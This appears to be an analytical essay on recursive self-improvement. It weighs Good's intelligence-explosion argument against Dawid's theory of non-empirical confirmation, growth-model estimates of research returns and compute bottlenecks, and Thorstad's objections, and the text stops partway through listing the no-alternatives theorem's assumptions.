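# How Much Credence Theoretical Arguments for Recursive Self-Improvement Deserve Without Experimental Confirmation

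## The self-improvement argument and the problem of trusting an untested theory

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round of improvement. The idea that such a process would run faster and faster goes back at least to 1965. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it stayed theoretical for over half a century. AI companies now pursue it openly, and AI already does part of the work of AI research, but nobody has observed a full cycle running without people. Those who expect rapid self-improvement therefore still rely heavily on theory. Physicists have long faced the question of how much credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) a theory can earn before anyone has tested it, and the philosopher of science Richard Dawid has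 given the most developed answer.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The central passage, which organism.earth reproduces among other quotations from Good, is three sentences long. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
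2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires repetition, with each better machine designing one better still. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves this implicit. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) argues that each system must be able to create a successor that exceeds it by a significant margin, and that this holds only if gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this last condition the proportionality thesis and considers it the most important assumption in the argument.

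The self-improvement argument could fail in several ways. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain that yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation improves on the last, but the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. Good's four steps are compatible with this outcome, so his "unquestionably" was too strong.

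Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing. It doesn't count against his argument, which is that such a machine, if built, would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Three claims of different strength

People who discuss self-improvement often have different claims in mind. The weakest is the speed-up claim, which is that AI makes AI research faster. The acceleration claim is that once AI does the research, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last, even if the amount of hardware stays fixed. The explosion claim adds that the acceleration is large enough to fit many years of progress into a year or less.

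An example with invented numbers shows how much these differ. Suppose capability doubled every 12 months until AI took over the research, which cut the next doubling to 8 months.

| Months needed for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up only | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Mild acceleration | 8 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 36.2 |
| Explosion | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.5 |

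In the bottom row, the last four doublings take seven and a half months, compared with four years at the old pace. But the first column is the same in every row. An observer who has seen only the drop from 12 months to 8 has good evidence for the speed-up claim but very little evidence about which row is right.

Recent work on AI draws the same distinction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites companies' reports of faster internal research and says that a version of the feedback loop already operates, but it reserves the term "software-driven intelligence explosion" for a loop that accelerates progress with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that AI doing a growing share of research does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026)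 adds that even if AI systems demonstrably became better at making improvements over a few generations, sustained acceleration would not necessarily follow.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) criticize writers who treat full automation of AI research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. In their models it isn't sufficient, because new ideas may get harder to find, or the feedback loop may stall for lack of an input such as data or computing power. They roughly estimate that the feedback exists and is getting stronger, but is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

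Inconsistent terminology makes the literature harder to read. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is far stronger than the explosion claim as defined above. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 that had to stop and ask whether the term applies when people still do some of the steps. Conitzer thinks that if it does, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Someone could agree and still consistently give the explosion claim a very low credence.

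### Credence and confirmation

Bayesian confirmation theory describes how evidence should change a credence. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.20 in the acceleration claim, and AI companies then report that AI has sped up their research. Such reports are very likely if the acceleration claim is true, say 0.9. They are also fairly likely if it is false, say 0.6, because a speed-up requires no acceleration. Bayes' rule gives the new credence:

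(0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

The reports confirm the claim only weakly. Several doublings in a row on fixed hardware, each faster than the one before, would be much less likely than these reports if the claim were false. If that probability were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same reader's credence in the claim would rise to about 0.69.

"Confirmation" here means any rise in a theory's probability, however small. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) concedes that this usage causes trouble, because many physicists reserve the word for a theory that has passed beyond reasonable doubt. Since a tiny rise is too little for a useful claim, he calls confirmation "significant" when it can lead to a substantial probability even for someone who began with low expectations.

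### Dawid's scheme

Ordinary evidence for a theory consists of data that the theory predicts. Dawid studies non-empirical evidence, meaning facts that a theory does not predict but that affect how likely it is to be true. His main example is string theory, which describes all particles and forces, including gravity, in terms of tiny vibrating strings, and which no experiment has yet been able to test. Its supporters point out that physicists have had great difficulty finding a promising alternative. String theory does not predict that difficulty, so any evidence the difficulty provides about the theory must be indirect.

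Dawid asks whether a theory is viable, which is a weaker standard than truth. A theory is viable if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect within a stated range of conditions, such as up to a certain energy in a particle collider. He chose this standard because physicists rely every day on theories they know are not strictly true. It also works well for self-improvement. Some growth models have capability reaching infinity on a particular date, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Such a model can still be viable over a limited range if it describes progress correctly until some physical or practical limit takes over.

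The obstacle to trusting any untested theory is underdetermination, which means that several theories fit the present data but predict different future data. The rows of the table above are a small example of this. If the number of possible rivals were unlimited, scientists would have no reason to expect that the theory they happened to think of was the viable one. So anyone who trusts a theory's predictions is assuming, usually without saying so, that few rivals are possible.

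Dawid treats this assumption as a hypothesis and looks for evidence about it. Facts about the research process, such as a long and fruitless search for alternatives, are more likely if few rivals are possible, so they raise the probability that few are. The fewer the possible rivals, in turn, the more likely the known theory is to be viable.

In *Non-Empirical But Scientific*, a 2017 letter in *Inference*, Dawid argues that physicists already reason this way when they have data. In the late 1990s, two groups measured distant supernovae and found a pattern of brightness suggesting that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The measurements were beyond doubt, but physicists spent several years eliminating other explanations before they agreed on what the measurements meant. To agree, they had to infer from the lack of any convincing alternative in sight that there was probably no alternative.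 If that inference has some force there, Dawid sees no reason to give it none where data are lacking. This seems right, but it does not follow that the inference is equally strong without measurements to work on.

An argument of this kind must meet three conditions to have a chance of being significant:

1. It starts from observations about the world. A theory's elegance does not qualify, and neither does a famous physicist's gut feeling. The outcome of a search for rivals does, because nobody could have read it off the theory itself.
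2. There is a hypothesis that predicts those observations and that, if true, makes the theory more likely to be viable. Some have proposed that a theory gains support when it leads to new mathematics. Dawid is doubtful, because it is hard to name a hypothesis that would connect the two.
3. The theory makes predictions that someone could test, at least once scientists understand it fully.

Dawid names three arguments that satisfy the conditions. The no-alternatives argument supports a theory when a serious search has found no rival. The argument from unexpected explanatory coherence supports a theory when it explains things that nobody designed it to explain. The meta-inductive argument supports a theory when similar theories in the same field have passed their tests.

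None of these suffices alone. Scientists may have found no rival because there is none, or because they were not clever or diligent enough, and the failed search cannot settle which. A good record for similar theories can help here, since a field full of scientists who overlook the right answer would not have built up such a record. Hence the rule that De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) state in *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*: an assessment needs at least two of the arguments together, and preferably all three. ("Meta-empirical" is Dawid's later name for "non-empirical".)

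Not every theory in physics does well under the scheme. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid themselves find that it gives no convincing support to MOND, a proposal to remove the need for dark matter by changing the laws of motion. William Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, reaches a similar conclusion, for now, about cosmic inflation, the popular theory that the very early universe expanded enormously in a brief moment.

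Dawid writes that non-empirical support has never been conclusive in any field of science, and he does not expect that to change in physics. In his view, it can become significant only where ordinary testing has confirmed something else in the same field. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016) accepts that scientists have always used non-empirical arguments to choose and trust theories, but he thinks relying on them too much makes science less reliable. He considers string theory a good example of this danger.

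### Can a forecast be graded like a physical theory?

Dawid wrote about physics, and his scheme may not apply to a claim about the future of technology. A theory such as general relativity accounts for many measurements, and a rival has to account for the same ones. The explosion claim instead predicts an event. If we can't tell which data a rival would have to match, we also can't tell how much a failed search for rivals would support the claim.

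An intelligence explosion would happen only once, but this is a smaller problem than it may seem. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger point out that palaeontologists and archaeologists also study single events, and that they too judge a hypothesis partly by whether anyone has found a convincing alternative. However, the philosopher Carol Cleland argues in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* that a hypothesis about the past is supported by identifying a common cause of the traces we find today. A hypothesis about a future explosion can't be supported this way, because the explosion has left no traces.

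Unlike a prediction of a particle's mass, a forecast about technology also depends on what people decide to do. Chalmers concludes only that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He defines these narrowly, so that they cannot be used to excuse every possible failure. He also notes that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Until its supporters choose a scale, the claim does not predict anything definite, and it does not meet Dawid's third condition.

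The self-improvement argument, however, has the problem that Dawid's scheme addresses, because rival hypotheses fit today's data but predict different futures. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) gives an example about superintelligence in general. The pessimistic hypothesis is that human technology cannot achieve superintelligence by 2100, except by extreme luck, and the optimistic hypothesis is that it can. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg wanted to accept the pessimistic hypothesis until somebody built such a machine. Häggström replied that an opponent could just as well accept the optimistic one until somebody proved that an insurmountable obstacle exists. He would put the burden of proof on neither side and weigh the evidence for both.

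Existing data also bear on the acceleration claim, which in general terms concerns how research progress responds to research effort. Economists have measured that relationship in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in those industries has required ever more effort. Supporters and critics of the claim both have to explain why AI research would or would not be different once AI supplies the effort.

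The scheme seems to fit the acceleration claim reasonably well, because that claim is general, has rivals, and predicts something measurable, the time between doublings. It fits the explosion claim less well, because that claim also requires the acceleration to be large and to last. The scheme is of little use for a forecast with a date, such as Good's.

Some of the responses that Ord lists, including speed limits on capability growth and enforced pauses, would help little after an explosion. Anyone deciding about them therefore has to use whatever credence is reasonable beforehand, even if a test could come within a few years. Dawid allows that scientists can ignore the stage between ignorance and knowledge when it is short, but these decisions have to be made during that stage.

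### Was the argument ever purely theoretical?

Before AI began to help with AI research, critics said that the self-improvement argument had no contact with data. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, the applied mathematician David Sumpter (2013) found nothing logically wrong with the arguments but called them "not related to any sense data". He imagined someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot for the first time and predicts flying machines that drop bombs. The prediction would eventually come true, but Sumpter thinks the neighbours would still be right to call it nonsense. One chariot is decent evidence that someone could build a four-wheeled wagon, but far too little evidence for flying machines that drop bombs.

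Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He listed several kinds of data that had contributed to the idea: the exponential growth of hardware performance, the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and research on the biases of human thinking. None of these implies an intelligence explosion, but researchers can check and revise each of them. He compared the subject with climate science, where researchers use models with testable parts to make claims about the distant future that nobody can test today. He granted that climate science has an incomparably firmer basis.

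Häggström also read Sumpter as inferring that an explosion must be very improbable because it is much harder to achieve than, for example, a robot that stays upright in the wind. That does not follow. Häggström put his chance of finishing a half marathon at about 0.97 and of finishing its first 500 metres at about 0.995, although the full race is many times harder. In the comments, Sumpter denied having called an explosion unlikely. He objected that he could not build any model for estimating its probability, because every candidate had too many parameters that he had no data to estimate.

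A post on Econlib (2013) argued more bluntly that real-world self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, and that the sensible default is "I'll believe it when I see it." This critic, too, was drawing on data, since the observation about levelling off is empirical. But Häggström accepted that growth must flatten eventually. He and his critics disagreed about whether it would flatten before or after machines had far surpassed human ability, and the general observation does not answer that.

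In our reading of the exchange, Häggström was right that the argument was never pure speculation. But the data he listed bear mostly on whether machines could match or surpass people, and little on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, on which the acceleration depends. Häggström himself named the return on cognitive investment as a key open question. On that point, Sumpter's complaint about missing parameters was fair in 2013. It is less fair now, because Cunningham and colleagues have collected estimates for several of the parameters, though very uncertain ones. They also listed the figures they would most like AI companies to publish: how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how research spending divides between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

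## How the argument works as a growth model

Better AI systems can do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for this kind of problem in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies, and Ord notes that several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it.

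### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of hardware can do. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Let R stand for research effort, counted in researchers of equal ability. Then:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52 percent faster. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same staff makes progress about 29 percent more slowly after each doubling of A.

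While people do the research, R depends on how many of them the labs hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, because the growth rate then rises as A rises. If r is less than 1, progress slows down.

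This ratio also describes research done by people, which is why economists can estimate it before AI takes over. Progress is steady when R^λ and A^β grow in step, and that happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R. So r, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. (In steady growth, cumulative research doubles as often as yearly research, so either will do as the measure of input.)

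If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) times as long as the last, or about 7 percent less time. If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take 0.93 months, 0.87 months and so on. These intervals add up to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 months, so in the equation infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^0.15 times as long as the last, or about 11 percent more time.

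How much this matters in the first year depends on the initial rate of progress. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. They guess that full automation might immediately cut this to a month or two. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the same hardware can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps many millions within a few years. The table gives the number of doublings in the first year after automation, with and without this immediate speedup.

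| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes 6 months | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| First doubling takes 1 month | 23.5 | 8.1 |

At the old pace of two doublings a year, 23.5 doublings would be almost twelve years of software progress, and 8.1 would be four. Without the jump, the two columns would be very hard to tell apart after a year. An r slightly above 1 is enough for the acceleration claim, but the explosion claim also needs a fast start or an r well above 1. With a fast start, even a process that is slowing down can make several years' progress in its first year, so a single year of very fast progress would not show that r is above 1.

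The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last when λ is 0.6, and 11 percent less when λ is 1. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden therefore treat the duplication of work separately from the difficulty of finding ideas. They also let the returns fall as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency.

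### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires the growth rates of software efficiency and research input. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on studies by the research group Epoch AI, which measured research input by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
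| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so a value below 1 is quite possible. Estimates also depend on the method of calculation. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the explosion hypothesis, Davidson and a co-author gave 1.51 for linear programming. When a reader pointed out that the original study's main model gives 1.08, the co-author replied that he had meant to use that study's simpler calculations because he trusted them more.

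Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments, each by as much as a factor of two. One is for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning a finished model, and the other is for new capabilities, which measurements of efficiency miss. These give a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, while the argument concerns hardware held fixed. The final range extends a factor of two either side of 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. The adjustments rest on judgment and are about as large as the measured values.

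Research input is hard to measure because ideas cross between fields. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people who invented those connections. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academics, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the measured growth of input and raise the estimate of r.

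Data on output are no better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model to a given capability. The estimates range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. The article gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. It notes that one of the studies, by the same author, assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

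Some earlier estimates of r assumed a threefold gain each year, which is 1.6 doublings. The newer guess of a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so it roughly doubles r if the inputs are the same. The ends of Epoch AI's interval would multiply the older values of r by 0.6 and by 3.6. That range is wide enough to move most of the estimates in the table from one side of 1 to the other.

Even with better data, the equation might fail at the speeds in question. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. After automation, research effort might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

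### When research also needs compute

AI researchers, human or artificial, need compute to test their ideas. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. If hardware is fixed, a huge workforce of AI researchers may have to wait for it. How much this slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, labs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute eventually achieves almost nothing.

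Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in each case. In the notation used above, with γ (gamma) for the weight of compute in research, the conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

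The top row gives the familiar condition that r is above 1. In the middle row, the need for compute shrinks r. If compute has a weight of one half, r is halved, which matches Eth and Davidson's cut from 1–4 to 0.5–2. If its weight is two thirds, their original range becomes 0.33–1.33, which is mostly below 1. The bottom row requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

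To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each for one lab in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay in this period, so they could look at how the labs responded.

The estimate of σ depends on which inputs the model uses. When the inputs are researchers and compute, σ is 2.58, which makes them easy to substitute, because labs shifted strongly towards compute as it got cheaper. When the inputs are researchers and near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments at the scale of the largest current models, σ is −0.10. Those models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if they could not do without them. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically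 indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two calculations disagree because they make different assumptions about how large experiments need to be. Cheaper compute lets researchers run many more experiments if they can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size, but not if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

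We put little weight on the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The calculation also controls for training compute, so only differences in staff numbers can affect the resulting value of σ.

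The first estimate uses better data, but it is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where an explosion is implausible in their model. The margin of error includes 1.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson defends the possibility of an explosion against the objection that limited compute would prevent it. He first considers a version of the objection based on figures from other industries. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If that held for AI research, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. Davidson thinks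 this ceiling is implausibly low, because those researchers could design better experiments, remove errors beforehand and stop unpromising runs early. He also points out that such studies often observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas in an explosion it would change by many orders of magnitude.

His main reply is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the compute each one takes. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow together, and the hardware is the only essential thing that stays fixed.

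A critic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better software doesn't increase their number if labs use the gains to build more capable models. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. He also notes that over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, but software progress did not slow down.

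The argument from the past ten years is weaker if much of that progress came from scaling. Epoch AI discusses a study that compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale of training (10^15 operations) and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. The total gain, extrapolated to 10^23 operations (near the frontier in 2024 and 2025), is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data, and the benefit of both grows with scale. If this is right, labs have gained more and more efficiency from a few old discoveries as they added compute, and those gains would stop growing if hardware were fixed.

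However, the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also believes that much of the progress came from better training data, and notes that capabilities recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow along with frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. The paper adds that a shortage of data could also slow progress, much more in some domains than in others.

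### Does twice the efficiency give twice the research?

The second equation replaces the R in the first with A. This substitution assumes that doubling the number of AI copies doubles research effort and that AI can do every part of the research. Neither assumption comes from the measurements of r.

A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* objected that many copies of one researcher are worth less than the same number of different people, because the copies share the same blind spots and science depends on disagreement. The co-author replied that the realistic alternative is a company that hires more and more engineers and has to accept less and less talented ones, whereas each copy of its best engineer is as good as the original and can learn new things. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns for a large number. We find this point hard to dismiss,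 because the argument concerns millions of copies. If returns diminish at a constant rate, the effect is the same as a lower λ, and r falls in proportion.

The first automated researchers may also be slow. Eth and Davidson consider that a system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts. This would make the initial jump smaller but would not change r.

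Ord's more basic objection is that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in intelligence. He regards this result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more useful. But the lower bound holds only if AI can already do the whole job, because even unlimited copies of a system that lacks an essential skill would still lack it.

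*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this problem in the model by reserving a share of the research tasks for people. That share shrinks as AI becomes more capable. The model therefore has two returns, one for how fast efficiency multiplies the available AI labour and one for how fast the human-only share stops holding research back. Both must be above 1 for an explosion. The estimates in the table above are mainly of efficiency, so even a reliable value of 2 would not show whether the second return is above 1.

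### The time each cycle takes

In the growth equation, each software improvement immediately starts to help with the next one. In reality, a lab has to build, train and deploy a new system first. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and in August 2026 he showed that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

When r is above 1, the equation has a vertical asymptote, a date before which A exceeds every finite level. Ord proves that when improvement comes in cycles, this happens only if the cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains from them add up without limit. Suppose the cycles take 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gain from each cycle. If they instead take 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many cycles fit into two months, and even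 a small fixed gain from each is enough to produce an asymptote.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, and expects training times to reach a minimum. Eth and Davidson argue that training need not remain slow. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a lab can finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computation. But they do not suggest that training times could keep falling forever.

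A floor on generation time rules out the asymptote, but growth can still accelerate. If every cycle takes two months, and the first brings one doubling of capability, the second two, the third three, and so on, the six cycles in the first year produce 21 doublings, and growth is faster still the following year. If each cycle instead brings the same percentage gain, growth becomes a steady exponential once generation times stop falling. Ord considers this pattern quite plausible. He describes acceleration as AI takes over the work, then steady growth at a machine's pace, and finally a levelling off as capability approaches some ceiling.

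On that path, the acceleration claim is true for a while, and whether the explosion claim is true depends on how far generation times fall before they reach their minimum. Ord's result mainly undermines forecasts that rely on a literal asymptote. He stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

### Thorstad's objections

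In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that such growth would occur. He grants that machines might reach human-level intelligence, but rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. The claim he rejects is stronger than the explosion claim, which sets no such endpoint.

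One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites pharmaceutical research, where a billion dollars bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, and computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The growth model already includes this effect as β, so the question is whether β is larger than λ. The chip example suggests a high r. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times in the same period, which makes r roughly 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI, though they suspect these are somewhat too high.

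Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If the steps that take up nine tenths of a process's time can become arbitrarily fast but the rest cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The slow part could be compute, tasks only humans can do, or training time. Progress could still become much faster than it is now, but acceleration would stop at that limit.

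Physical limits are a weaker objection to the software argument. Thorstad's examples are chips that overheat and transistors only about ten atoms wide, but the argument doesn't assume that chips will improve. Software must have limits too, and Eth and Davidson accept that r will eventually fall to zero. They see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also expect that training the first fully automated researchers will take far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which would leave a lot of room to improve efficiency. These are fair reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't establish whether r would stay above 1 for five more doublings or fifty.

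He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord notes that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. But neither scale shows how much research a more capable system gets done. Thorstad observes that the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

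Thorstad's remaining reason is that the hypothesis is extraordinary and so needs strong evidence, which he thinks Chalmers doesn't provide. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, and suggests that a small difference in ability led to a large difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns would stay high through a long series of improvements.

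Ord, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts a measured value above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and a value below it as some evidence against one.

*Rebooting the singularity* replies to Thorstad and other sceptics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't support the strong version. The paper's case for the strong version rests on empirical evidence and a growth model, including estimates of r like those above. We think Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that growth would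 keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude. But he has not shown that r is below 1, and the existing estimates slightly favour a value above 1, even before any allowance for compute.

### Which premises rest on data

| Premise | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Measured | Research productivity in many industries |
| AI software becomes several times more efficient each year | Measured, very roughly | Best guess 10 times, interval 2 to 50 |
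| r was above 1 while people did the research and compute grew | Measured, but uncertain | 1.4 in computer vision, range 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Researchers can replace compute | Measured, with contradictory results | σ of 2.58 or about 0, from four labs |
| r is above 1 with hardware fixed | Extrapolated | Past estimates, reduced by judgment |
| Small experiments are a good guide to large models | Extrapolated | Some successes, such as GPT-4 |
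| r stays above 1 for many doublings | Extrapolated | Arguments that the limits of software are far away |
| Twice as many AI copies do twice as much research | Assumed | Comparison with hiring people |
| AI can do every research task | Assumed | Built into the simplest model |
| Each cycle can keep getting shorter | Assumed | Possible gains in training efficiency |

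## The argument from the absence of alternatives

Several premises of the growth model are extrapolations or assumptions that nobody has been able to test. A supporter could still offer indirect evidence. People have argued about self-improvement since 1965, and perhaps nobody has found a convincing account of AI progress without acceleration. This would be Dawid's no-alternatives argument, which treats a failed search for rival theories as support for a theory.

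### The theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search can raise a theory's probability even if nobody has tested the theory. The proof uses four variables:

- whether the theory is viable
- how many rivals are possible, including those nobody has thought of
- how difficult the problem is, given the scientists' ability and resources
- whether scientists have found a rival so far

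A rival theory must meet the field's theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make predictions that future experiments could distinguish from those of other theories. Two theories with identical predictions count as one. So do two versions of a theory that differ only in a detail, such as a parameter's value, because changing a number is much easier than inventing a new mechanism.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

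1. The failed search bears on viability only through the number of rivals. Someone who already knew that number would learn nothing more about the theory from the failure.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
3. At a given difficulty, more rivals never make a failed search more likely. With a given number of rivals, more difficulty never makes it less likely.
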